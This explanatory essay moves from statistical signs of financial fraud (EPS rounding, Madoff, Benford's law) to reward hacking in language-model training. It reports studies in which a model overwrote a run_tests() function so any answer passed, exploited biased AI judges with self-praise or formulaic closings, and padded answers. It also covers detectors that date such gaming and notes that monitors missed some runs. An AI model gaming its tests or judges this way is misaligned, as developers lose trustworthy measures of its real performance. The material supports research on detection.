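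### Missing 4s in earnings per share

Companies also have a reason to push earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares) up to the next cent. Suppose a company with 100 million shares makes a profit of $12.4 million. Its earnings per share are 12.4 cents, which it reports as 12. An extra $100,000 of profit, less than 1%, would raise the figure to 12.5 cents, which it could report as 13. At 12.1 cents, it would need an extra $400,000. Rounding up takes the least extra profit when the first decimal is a 4, so if managers often push earnings up this way, 4s will be unusually rare.

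Malenko, Grundfest and Shen (2023), in *Quadrophobia*, found a widespread and persistent shortage of 4s. Companies with a history of avoiding them were more likely to later restate their accounts, face SEC enforcement or be sued by shareholders. They also found that the shortage was greater where executives' pay depended more on the share price, and where a company expected to break the terms of its loans. An earlier version (Grundfest and Malenko, 2009) found that the shortage grew when financial analysts began following a company and declined when they stopped. Missing one analyst's forecast by a cent can hurt the share price, so we would expect this pattern if managers were rounding up to please investors.

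A shortage of 4s is weak evidence about any single company. According to the insurance broker Woodruff Sawyer, one version of the research covered 951,612 quarterly reports from 25,189 companies, or about 38 reports each. If every digit is equally likely, an honest company has a 0.9³⁸, or 1.8%, chance of reporting no 4s in 38 quarters. If all 25,189 companies were honest and had 38 reports each, about 460 would have no 4s by chance. Grundfest and Malenko also note that companies may avoid 4s through proper accounting. A manager choosing between two reasonable estimates of bad debts can legally choose the one that adds a cent, provided there is a sound basis for it.

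The SEC nevertheless used the idea to look for cases. By June 2018 it had asked at least 10 companies about adjustments that could have raised their earnings per share, according to BloombergQuint's *Better to Round Up Than Down* (2018). In September 2020 the SEC announced the first settlements from its EPS Initiative. Interface, a carpet-tile manufacturer, paid $5 million over accounting entries that helped it meet analysts' forecasts in 2015 and 2016 but lacked proper support. Healthcare Services Group paid $6 million in 2021 for failing to record the likely cost of lawsuits on time. In 2022 the pest-control company Rollins paid $8 million for reducing its reserves without adequate justification to gain an extra cent per share. The companies neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. Those findings concerned the missing justification for the entries, not the rounding alone.

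### Madoff's steady returns

Results that vary too little can also be suspicious. In December 2008 the American financier Bernard Madoff admitted that his investment business was a Ponzi scheme, which pays existing investors with money from new ones. His clients' statements showed a total of about $65 billion, most of which did not exist.

Fairfield Sentry, the largest fund that passed its clients' money to Madoff, reported average returns of about 10.5% a year from late 1990 to October 2008. Many honest funds did as well over shorter periods, but Fairfield Sentry's returns varied unusually little, with a standard deviation of about 2.5% a year, roughly a sixth of the stock market's. Fewer than one month in ten showed a loss, and the worst loss was under 1%.

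Madoff said he used a "split-strike conversion", a genuine strategy that combines shares in large American companies with options on a share index. The fund buys put options, which pay out if the index falls below a set level. It helps to pay for them by selling call options, which give the buyer any gains above a higher level. Suppose the index is at 100, the puts protect against falls below 98, the calls give away gains above 102, and the calls sell for what the puts cost. If the index falls by 5%, the fund loses 2%. If it rises by 5%, the fund gains 2%. Between those limits the fund moves with the index.

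Such a fund is less volatile than the market, but it still loses money in most months when the market does. If monthly market returns follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 4%, the correlation between the fund and the market is about 0.9. Fairfield Sentry's returns hardly followed the market. Madoff claimed to move into government debt when he expected trouble, but to get those returns he would have had to anticipate almost every fall for 18 years. Carole Bernard and Phelim Boyle simulated the strategy in *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns* (2009) and concluded it could not plausibly have produced his record.

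Harry Markopolos, an options specialist in Boston, had reached the same conclusion nearly a decade earlier, after his employer asked him to copy Madoff's results. He first took his concerns to the SEC in 2000. In November 2005 he sent it a longer document, *The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud*, which listed about 30 warning signs. He thought Madoff was more likely running a Ponzi scheme than trading ahead of orders from customers of his brokerage, which is illegal but would have produced real profits.

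Markopolos's strongest argument concerned the amount of money involved rather than the smoothness of the returns. He estimated that Madoff was managing $20 billion to $50 billion, which was too much for the stated strategy because there were not enough options on the index in existence to protect it. Madoff could have arranged private contracts with banks, but the banks would have had to hedge in the same public market, where traders would have noticed.

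The SEC's inspector general investigated why the warnings had failed and reported in August 2009. The agency had received six substantial complaints since 1992 and conducted five examinations and investigations, but had never checked Madoff's trades with an independent party. The staff who handled the 2005 complaint had little experience of Ponzi schemes. They were wary of Markopolos, who had neither invested with Madoff nor worked for him, and they accepted implausible answers from Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange. In 2006 Madoff gave them his account number at the clearing house that holds most American shares. He expected to be exposed within days, but the staff never asked the clearing house what the account contained.

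### Testing hedge-fund returns for smoothness

Most funds with smooth returns are not Ponzi schemes. Some own assets that rarely trade, such as property or loans to small companies, and have to estimate what they are worth. An estimate tends to lag behind the true value, so the fund reports part of this month's gain or loss in later months. Mila Getmansky, Andrew Lo and Igor Makarov described the effect in *An Econometric Model of Serial Correlation and Illiquidity in Hedge Fund Returns* (2004):

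reported returnₜ = θ₀Rₜ + θ₁Rₜ₋₁ + θ₂Rₜ₋₂, where θ₀ + θ₁ + θ₂ = 1

Rₜ is the true return in month t, and the θs are the shares of each return that the fund reports in the same month and the two that follow. If the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and true returns are independent from month to month, the reported standard deviation is √(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or 62% of the true one, and consecutive months' reported returns have a correlation of 0.55. The long-run average return is unchanged, so the fund looks much safer than it is without inventing any profit.

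A manager who deliberately spreads out gains and losses would produce the same correlation, so smoothness alone does not distinguish deliberate smoothing from slow valuations. Nicolas Bollen and Veronika Pool proposed a more specific test in *Conditional Return Smoothing in the Hedge Fund Industry* (2008). Managers who fear that clients will withdraw their money have a reason to delay losses but not gains. Such a manager might report a true return of −4% as −2% this month and carry the rest over to the next, but report a 4% gain all at once. The correlation between months would then be stronger after losses than after gains, whereas slow valuations should normally delay both equally.

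This asymmetry is better evidence of gaming than smoothness is, but it too can have an innocent cause. Some assets trade much less when prices fall, so honest estimates may lag more in bad months than in good ones.

In *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?* (2009), Bollen and Pool combined the monthly returns of many hedge funds and looked for a gap at zero, as Burgstahler and Dichev had in company profits. They found far more small gains than small losses. The gap was absent in the three months before an audit, and among funds whose assets were easy to value. Managers' skill at avoiding losses would not explain this pattern, because that skill should not have disappeared before audits. Bollen and Pool concluded that some managers had reported small losses as gains to attract and keep investors.

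Madoff claimed to own shares in some of the largest American companies, whose prices anyone could look up every day, so illiquid assets could not have explained his smooth returns.

### Benford's law and its limits

The digits in a set of accounts can also provide a baseline. In many collections of numbers, far more begin with 1 than with 9. Benford's law gives the expected share of numbers whose first digit is d:

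P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |

Steady growth can produce this pattern. A company whose sales grow by 10% a year takes 7.3 years to go from $1 million to $2 million, but only 1.1 years to go from $9 million to $10 million. Its sales figure begins with 1 for 30% of the time it takes to grow from $1 million to $10 million, and the cycle then repeats.

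Benford's law tends to hold for numbers that range from tens to millions, especially if they come from multiplying other quantities, such as price and volume to get sales. It does not hold for numbers that people assign, such as invoice numbers, or for numbers in a narrow range. If every pupil in a school is between 120 and 190 centimetres tall, every height begins with 1.

Dan Amiram, Zahn Bozanic and Ethan Rouen applied the law to company accounts in *Financial Statement Errors* (2015). They took the first digits of all the figures in a company's annual financial statements and measured how far they were from Benford's shares:

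deviation = (1/9) Σ |observed share of d − P(d)|, added up over the nine digits

When companies corrected misstated accounts, the corrected figures followed Benford's law more closely than the originals. Both sets of figures came from the same company, so its size and type of business cannot explain the difference. Larger deviations from the law also helped predict misstatements that the SEC later pursued.

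The measure is very noisy for a single company. Even if 100 figures follow the law, chance alone produces an average deviation of about 2.3 percentage points. Auditors often use a cutoff of 1.5 points, which the accountant Mark Nigrini proposed for much larger sets of data. Most honest companies with 100 figures would fail that test.

Serious fraud may also barely change the digits. In the earlier example of an invented $1 million sale, the first digit of sales stays the same. Only the first digits of receivables, profit and any totals that depend on them change. These changes would be hard to see among 100 figures.

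Another problem is that invented numbers can also follow Benford's law. In *Not the First Digit!* (2007), the sociologist Andreas Diekmann asked students to make up regression coefficients, which estimate the size of an effect, to support a given hypothesis. The first digits of the invented coefficients came close to the law, as did those of genuine coefficients from a sociology journal. The second and later digits were more likely to show that the coefficients were invented. In *Benford's Law and Fraud Detection* (2010), Diekmann and Ben Jann argued that a digit test is worthwhile only if genuine numbers follow the law and invented ones do not, and that many applications of the test establish neither condition.

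Joseph Deckert, Mikhail Myagkov and Peter Ordeshook, in *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud* (2011), found that vote counts could deviate from Benford's law in honest elections and follow it in fraudulent ones. They compared the law's success rate in detecting fraud to a coin toss.

A digit test works better when it looks for a pattern that a particular motive would produce. In 1988 Charles Carslaw studied the second digits of New Zealand companies' profits and found too many 0s and too few 9s, as if managers had pushed figures such as $1.9 million up to $2.0 million. The following year Jacob Thomas found the same pattern in American profits and the reverse in losses. Managers who want to look good would push profits up to round numbers but keep losses just below them, and few innocent explanations predict opposite patterns in profits and losses.

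## Sudden jumps in reward during machine-learning training

In reinforcement learning, the average reward at each training step is closely comparable to a fund's monthly returns. It can rise steeply within a few dozen steps when a model finds a flaw in the scoring. Developers have good reason to investigate such a jump, but legitimate learning can also cause one, for example when a model first gets the required answer format right. Many exploits spread without any visible jump in reward.

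### How a rare exploit takes over

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, Aria Wong and colleagues built a training environment with a deliberate loophole. They trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on 992 medium- or high-difficulty programming problems. They told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would check its solution, but did not show it the function. If the model wrote its own run_tests(), that version replaced the real one and could approve any answer.

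Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts. It found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, it hacked in about 79% of its responses to a separate set of test problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem but still wrote its own test function. Wong and colleagues also trained a model on the same problems without the loophole, and its hacking rate stayed close to zero, so the behaviour came from the loophole and not from practice at programming.

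As with the kernel-writing models in *Kevin*, the training method compared each attempt with others in its group, in this case 16 attempts at the same problem. An attempt's advantage is the number of standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. A correct solution or a successful hack earned 3.5 points, and a failed attempt usually earned 0.5 for its format. If one attempt is a hack and the other 15 fail with 0.5 points each, the hack has an advantage of 3.9. As hacks become more common, each has a smaller advantage, but training reinforces more of them. If all 16 attempts are hacks, every advantage is zero, so training reinforces none of them.

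Training can reinforce a hack only after one occurs. The model made 256 attempts at each step, so if 0.09% of them involved a hack or an attempted hack, about one step in five would include one. Each time training reinforces a successful hack, further hacks become more likely.

The table gives an invented example. At first, the model hacks in 0.1% of attempts, and training raises the odds of hacking by 10% at every step. When the model doesn't hack, it solves 20% of the problems.

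| Training step | Attempts that hack | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.10 |
| 24 | 1.0% | 1.12 |
| 48 | 8.9% | 1.31 |
| 72 | 48.9% | 2.27 |
| 96 | 90.4% | 3.27 |

The odds grow at the same pace throughout, but the reward curve looks almost flat for the first half and then climbs steeply. A jump therefore marks when an exploit became common, which may be long after the model first used it. In real training, the pace would vary from step to step.

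An exploit can spread even if it often fails, as long as it earns more than the alternatives. In one run, Wong and colleagues penalised hacks using a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time. A hack the monitor caught earned 0.5 points, the same as an honest failure, and a hack it missed earned 3.5. Hacks therefore earned an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points, more than an honest failure, and hacking spread.

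### Why the timing is hard to predict

Developers might hope to judge the risk by measuring how often a model hacks before training. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, tested this idea on 325 training runs, most of which used the same run_tests() loophole. They varied the size of the model, the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem and the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks:

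onset = min{t : Hₜ ≥ 0.5}

Hₜ is the share of attempts at step t that are hacks. In the invented example, onset would come at step 73.

A model that hacked more often before training could take much longer to reach onset than one that hardly hacked. One likely reason is that correct solutions compete with hacks. If a group of 16 contains one hack and eight correct solutions, the hack's advantage is 0.9, compared with 3.9 if it were the only rewarded solution, and training reinforces each correct solution as strongly as the hack.

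Competition may also explain why onset came relatively early when the model saw the easiest problems first. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few honest solutions compete with hacks. Onset also tended to come earlier when the model made more attempts at each problem. If 0.1% of attempts are hacks, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 64 has a 6.2% chance.

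The most common shortcut at the start of training is not always the one that takes over. In a second loophole, the prompt included a few example tests, and any program that passed them earned full reward. Before training, the model often wrote faulty programs that happened to pass the examples. It much less often wrote programs that contained the expected answers, but these eventually dominated. One such program, for a problem about colouring a grid, returned the right number for three particular grid sizes and 0 for all others.

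Onset also varied between runs of the same recipe. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight recipes ten times and repeatedly split the ten runs into two groups of five. The two groups' median onsets differed by 23.5% on average, and by almost 45% for one recipe. A developer who completes one run without a jump therefore can't assume that the next run of the same recipe won't have one.

SimHack is a simulator designed to predict this spread of outcomes. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities that the model will solve it, hack it or do neither. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of attempts and uses patterns learned from earlier training runs to update the probabilities, including those for other problems. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict onset in the 4-billion-parameter model. Its median error averaged 11.3%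 across the eight recipes.

That is about half the error from using five real runs to predict five others. The comparison somewhat favours the simulator, because averaging over 100 simulated runs reduces the effect of chance, while a median from five real runs is noisy. SimHack also ranked the recipes fairly well, with a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual order. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose four ways of ordering the problems. In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones.

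The simulator needs earlier runs in which someone has already identified the hacks, so it can't warn developers of an exploit they have never seen. It can help them delay one that they know about but cannot fully remove. The evidence comes from only two loopholes and two small models of the same family.

### A judge with a known bias

Tests can show whether a solution to a programming problem works. For essays or medical advice, developers often use another language model as a judge, which scores each answer against a list of criteria called a rubric. The judge may also favour features unrelated to quality, such as confident language. A model in training can learn to produce those features, and the developers may have no reliable score that would reveal this.

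Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the problem visible by adding a bias of their own. Their environment, CHERRL, uses one AI judge for the reference reward and a second to check for a chosen feature:

proxy reward = reference reward + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if the answer contains the feature and 0 if it does not. The researchers tested four features: particular words, friendly closing phrases, self-praise and a rigid three-part format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions, giving eight settings.

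Wang and colleagues required two signs before saying that hacking had begun. The first is the reward gap, the average difference between the proxy and reference rewards. Because the bonus is 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means 20% of answers contain the feature.

The second sign is how common the feature is among answers with a proxy reward of at least 0.99. An answer without the feature needs an almost perfect reference reward to reach that level, while an answer with it needs only 0.49. Suppose 10% of answers contain the feature, and 60% of those reach 0.99, compared with 5% of the other answers. The feature then appears in 57% of the top-scoring answers, though it is still uncommon overall.

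Onset is the first step at which both signs, averaged over five steps to reduce noise, pass their thresholds. Since any choice of thresholds is somewhat arbitrary, Wang and colleagues tried 12 combinations, with thresholds of 0.08 to 0.12 for the gap and 15% to 30% for the share. They reported the most common result as the onset and the earliest and latest as a range.

| Task and feature | Onset | Range | Odds ratio |
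|---|---|---|---|
| Health, friendly closing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Health, particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions, three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| Health, three-part format | no hacking | – | – |
| Instructions, friendly closing | no hacking | – | – |

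The odds ratio is the odds of finding a feature in a successful answer divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one, measured here over the first 60 steps, before any hacking. Self-praise, which spread late, had a ratio just over 0.5, so it was more common in unsuccessful answers. The features that spread early had ratios close to 1. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training holds back a feature that accompanies unsuccessful answers until the model has explored enough to find the bonus. Six runs are too few to establish this, but the pattern is consistent with SimHack's finding that the initial rate of hacking is not enough to predict onset.

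In the two settings without hacking, the feature was rare in that kind of task, and the researchers think longer training might have uncovered it. A model can therefore finish training with a flawed judge and show no sign of the flaw.

The size of the bonus affected how soon the model exploited it. When the bonus rewarded particular words in health answers, those words reached 20% of top-scoring answers at step 139 with a bonus of 0.3, and at step 80 with a bonus of 1.0.

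After onset, use of the feature generally rose quickly, by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the three-part format, whose share of top-scoring answers took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. This was probably because the format was difficult for the model. When Wang and colleagues asked for it directly, the model produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A flaw that is hard to exploit can therefore produce a slow rise that looks like ordinary learning.

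Hacking could seriously damage the model's real ability. On a health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with an unaltered judge, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. But the model that learned friendly closings scored 43.2, slightly above its starting score. By definition, onset marks when a shortcut spreads, whether or not the answers get worse.

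The reference reward also comes from an AI judge, which could be biased. Two of the researchers scored a sample of answers by hand and differed from the judge by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such errors cancel out of the reward gap because both scores include the same reference reward, but they make it harder to tell exactly when quality stopped improving.

### Finding onset in training logs

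Developers outside such an experiment see only the proxy reward. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether automated detectors could use an ordinary training log to identify when the gaming began. The log contained the task, answer, rubric and total score for each attempt. The detectors had no access to the reference reward or the bonus.

The researchers built a detection agent, a language model with tools for reading answers, counting phrases and running calculations. It compares answers from early and late in training and proposes a feature that may have earned extra reward. It then measures how common that feature was at various training steps and searches more closely around the point where the feature started to become more common.

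For comparison, Wang and colleagues gave the same logs to Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, running on several different models. They also tested two fixed monitors, which evaluated three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The monitors evaluated each step separately and had no tools for comparing steps. The table shows each detector's total error in dating the onset of hacking across the six runs where it occurred.

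| Detector | Runs missed | Total error in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 120 |
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 167 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 198 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet | 0 | 269 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus | 0 | 274 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku | 0 | 420 |
| Fixed monitor without scores | 3 | 217 on the other three |
| Fixed monitor with scores | 3 | 300 on the other three |

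The best agent's total error was 120 steps, and 82 of those came from the slow three-part format run. Its estimate for that run, step 383, was still within the range of 301 to 443. Claude Code, using the same underlying model, had a total error of 198 steps, which suggests that the best agent's search procedure and specialised tools helped.

The fixed monitors missed all three health runs. A health answer that ends with an offer to help further looks normal, and only a comparison over time shows that nearly all answers have come to end that way. Giving the monitors the scores did not help, because they still evaluated each step separately. An agent can also fail if it compares too few steps. In an early trial, an agent compared mainly the first and last steps of a run and put onset at step 631, the final step, instead of step 116.

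All six runs contained hacking, so the test could not measure the agent's false positive rate. A detector that reported hacking in every log would also have missed none of them. Wang and colleagues had two settings without hacking but did not include them in the test. Until someone tests the agent on runs without hacking, its alerts are hard to interpret.

The agent was also better at identifying when an exploit began than what it was. In the run with friendly closings, the best version labelled the exploit "meta-commentary padding", and the other version described self-praise in health answers as a format template. A developer who relied on these labels might fix the wrong flaw. The test also used completed logs from models that had not been trained against the detector. A model that had been might learn to hide its hacks.

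### Outlier detectors on the reward

A less demanding approach is to look for unusual values in the reward itself. The simplest rule flags any change of more than three standard deviations, though how well it works depends on what it compares.

In the invented example of a spreading hack, the average reward over 256 attempts would vary by about 0.08 from step to step by chance alone. At the steepest part of the curve, hacking adds only about 0.06 per step. A rule that compares each step with the one before would probably miss the hack's spread, although the average reward triples in under 100 steps. A rule that compares each step with the start of training would flag the run at around step 49, when about 9% of attempts are hacks, but it would also flag any model that had improved by the same amount without hacking.

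An isolation forest can consider several features at once. It repeatedly splits the data at random, for example into episodes with an average reward above or below 10, until each episode is alone. Unusual episodes take fewer splits to isolate:

anomaly score = 2^(−average splits needed / splits expected for a typical case)

In a sample of 256 episodes, a typical one takes about ten splits and scores 0.5. One that takes only four scores 0.76.

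Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, used an isolation forest to detect reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the reward signal itself. They tested it on AI agents that played video games, controlled simulated robots and navigated grids. The isolation forest examined ten features of the rewards in each episode, including the average, the trend and the number of changes larger than three standard deviations. It flagged 74.8% of the hacked episodes (recall), and 72.1% of the episodes it flagged were hacked (precision).

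Shihab and colleagues combined an isolation forest with five other detectors, for signs such as unusual sequences of actions or a proxy reward that had drifted away from the true objective. Together the six had a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%. Removing the isolation forest lowered precision by less than one percentage point, while removing a detector that compared the proxy reward with the true objective lowered it by more than six. In this study, then, examining the pattern of the rewards added little to comparing them with the true objective.

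Shihab and colleagues calculated the precision and recall figures only from the 2,156 episodes, out of 15,247, that three experts had labelled. They counted each of the other episodes as hacked if at least three of the six detectors agreed, so including those episodes would have made the test of the detectors circular.

The experts judged that 21.3% of those episodes involved hacking. Given that base rate, the combined detectors must have flagged about 6% of honest episodes. If only 2% of episodes were hacked, the same error rates would make roughly four out of five flags false, a precision of about 21%.

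The evidence on tampering is even more limited, because three other kinds of hacking made up about 90% of the hacked episodes, leaving fewer than 50 for tampering and two further kinds combined. If the isolation forest's precision refers only to tampering, it is based on at most about 50 flags and could easily be wrong by 10 percentage points or more.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) is a revised version of the earlier paper. Its abstract attributes the same 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall to a new method, the Evaluator Stress Test, but its appendices describe the same six detectors and 2,156 episodes as before. The figures therefore support the original detectors and are not evidence that the new method works.

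The new method changes an answer's format while keeping its content, then changes its content while keeping its format, and compares the effects on the judge's score:

share due to format = format effect / (format effect + content effect)

Suppose an answer loses 2 points when its bullet points become paragraphs and 0.5 points when its content changes. Formatting's share of the combined loss is 2 / 2.5 = 0.8, above the cutoff of 0.6, so the method flags the answer as a likely case of gaming.

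Akter and colleagues tested a version of this system that also tracks whether the judge still agrees with human raters, using 1,200 language-model answers that people had labelled. They report 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall, but these figures are identical to those for one judge on one task, the best of eight judge-task combinations. Another table in the paper gives 71.7% and 75.2% for the full system on all 1,200 answers, which is more plausible as an overall result.

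The stress test caught only 11% to 18% of exploits that did not depend on format, such as invented citations. Tracking the judge's agreement with human raters caught 67% to 71% of them, but this requires people to keep rating answers during training.

### Gaming without a jump

In Shihab and colleagues' experiments, hacking emerged gradually in 67% of cases and suddenly in 24%, and it came and went in the remaining 9%. The share of sudden onsets rose to 34% with a training method that explores new behaviour aggressively.

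In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt gave flawed rewards to agents of different abilities. In a traffic simulation, they rewarded agents for the cars' average speed, although the true aim was to keep journeys short. Less capable agents helped cars to merge onto a motorway. Beyond a certain model size, agents instead blocked the slip road, which kept the motorway moving fast but left other cars waiting, and true performance fell abruptly. This result helps to explain why researchers expect jumps. But the break appeared in a comparison of agents of increasing ability, so researchers can't rely on seeing a jump within one training run.

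Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found a much smoother pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large AI judge in place of human opinion and trained smaller judges to imitate it. They then trained a language model to please a smaller judge, and used the large one only to check the results. The proxy reward kept rising, while the large judge's score rose at first and then fell. The large judge's score approximately followed the formula

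R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point, α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's flaws erode the gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, true quality peaks at 1.79 when d is about 4.5, then falls to 0.79 by d = 10, while the proxy reward keeps rising smoothly.

An outlier detector would not flag such a curve. A developer could discover the decline by regularly checking a reference reward, or might notice the answers changing, such as by getting longer.

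## Growing answers and missing effort in model outputs

Developers track the length of a model's answers during training because length is easy to measure and often changes when a model games its judge. Human raters tend to prefer longer answers, perhaps because length suggests thoroughness. A reward model, which is trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer, can learn to score longer answers higher. The model in training can then get more reward by writing more.

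In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in training came from length. They used three collections of paired answers: general questions rated by people, technical questions ranked by readers' upvotes, and conversations with automatically generated preferences. The preferred answer was the longer one in 56%, 60% and 63% of pairs, a mild bias. The reward models trained on these pairs favored length much more strongly, with average correlations between length and reward of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 among eight answers to the same question.

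Reinforcement learning against these reward models made answers longer in all three settings. Answers to general questions grew the most, from an average of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230. To see whether they had improved in any other way, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band:

share of gain not due to length = average gain within bands / total gain

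Suppose short answers earn 1 point and long ones earn 2, and training raises both scores by 0.1. Training also raises the proportion of long answers from 20% to 80%. The average reward rises from 1.2 to 1.9. The shift toward long answers accounts for 0.6 of that 0.7 gain, or about 86%.

In the real data, length accounted for 98% of the gain on general questions, 73% in conversations and 47% on technical questions. The 98% figure is uncertain because few length bands contained answers from both before and after training. When the researchers kept the model closer to its starting point, so that the lengths overlapped more, the share was 85%. The technical answers were already near the length limit, which left less to gain by writing more.

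Singhal and colleagues then trained models with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. A panel of AI evaluators preferred the results to the starting model's answers 56% to 64% of the time, almost the same as with the full reward models. The evaluators may have favoured length too, but that cannot fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model did less well than training for length in all three settings, even where the picked answers were longer. Training for length had apparently made the answers more descriptive as well, so a gain that comes with length can still be a real improvement.

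Later work found that the bias persisted but varied between judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five AI judges preferred answers with added filler, one slightly preferred the shorter version and one was almost neutral. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that an older reward model favoured wordy answers, while newer ones could overcorrect and penalise them. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found a bias related to length in all five 2026 language-model judges it tested, although their well-known bias towards an answer's position had almost disappeared. By contrast, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a negligible length bias in 21 judges, but cautions that it used only one rubric and one way of measuring the bias. Developers therefore need to test their own judge on their own task.

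### Three causes of longer answers

Besides padding, answers may grow because a model is learning to reason at greater length, which helps it solve problems. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with automatic rewards for correct answers and the right format. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that both its average answer length and its performance rose during training. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). An automatic check decided whether each answer was right, so padding could not have impressed a judge.

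Longer reasoning does not by itself produce better answers. When researchers rewarded length directly in *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), the answers became much longer but no more accurate. Answer length also depends on the training questions. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a model whose answers shrank sharply when it trained on one set of problems and grew when the researchers added a second set that needed more complex reasoning.

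A third cause lies in the training formula. DeepSeek used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which, like the training method in the run_tests() experiment, compares each answer with others in its group. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that GRPO can lengthen wrong answers even when neither the reward nor the problem favours length. Apart from a limit on the size of each update, GRPO maximises

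(1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ ρᵢₜ Aᵢ

G is the number of answers in the group, Lᵢ is the number of tokens in answer i, and Aᵢ is the answer's advantage, measured in standard deviations as before. The inner sum runs over the answer's tokens, and ρᵢₜ is the updated model's probability for token t divided by the probability before the update. Training therefore makes the tokens of right answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely. The term 1/Lᵢ spreads each answer's reward or penalty across all its tokens.

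Suppose a group contains two right answers, with a reward of 1, and two wrong ones, with a reward of 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. One wrong answer is 200 tokens long and the other 1,000:

- short wrong answer: −1 / 200 = −0.005 per token
- long wrong answer: −1 / 1,000 = −0.001 per token

Training discourages each token of the short answer five times as strongly as each token of the long one, so when the model keeps getting a question wrong, its wrong answers will tend to get longer. Among right answers, the formula favours short ones.

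Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which replaces the answer's length with a constant and no longer divides by the standard deviation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems with each version. At first, length and reward rose together under both. Under GRPO, answers kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on test problems, with similar accuracy.

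This does not show how much of the growth in R1-Zero's answers came from the formula, since Liu and colleagues did not retrain that model. The problem also occurs outside GRPO. They checked five open-source implementations of PPO, an older training method whose formula does not divide by length, and found that all five divided by length anyway. Two came from teams that had reproduced R1-Zero's growing answers and treated the growth as a sign of developing reasoning.

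### Telling the causes apart

All three causes can produce the same rising line on a chart of average length. The table lists what a developer would expect to find with further measurements if only one cause were present.

| Cause | Reference reward or accuracy | Where answers grow | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding for a judge | Flat or falling while the proxy reward rises | Wherever the judge rewards length | Compare rewards at matched length |
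| Useful reasoning | Rising | Mainly on hard problems | See whether accuracy falls when the reasoning is cut short |
| Division by length | Little affected | Mainly in wrong answers | Train again without the division |

Comparing rewards at matched length shows how much of a gain came with length, but not whether the extra text was useful. Length will account for much of the improvement even if longer answers are more informative. A developer needs a reference reward to distinguish useful text from padding.

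Measuring the lengths of right and wrong answers separately can reveal the effect of the formula. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) did this for a small model trained with GRPO. The model's wrong answers became longer while its right answers stayed about the same length, and the wrong answers accounted for most of the rise in average length.

However, wrong answers are often longer for other reasons. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that longer answers were more likely to be wrong across six sets of maths problems, even when they were well below the length limit. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), right answers were shorter than wrong ones at every level of difficulty, although training had not made answers longer overall. A difference in length between right and wrong answers is therefore normal, and the warning sign is a difference that grows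 during training.

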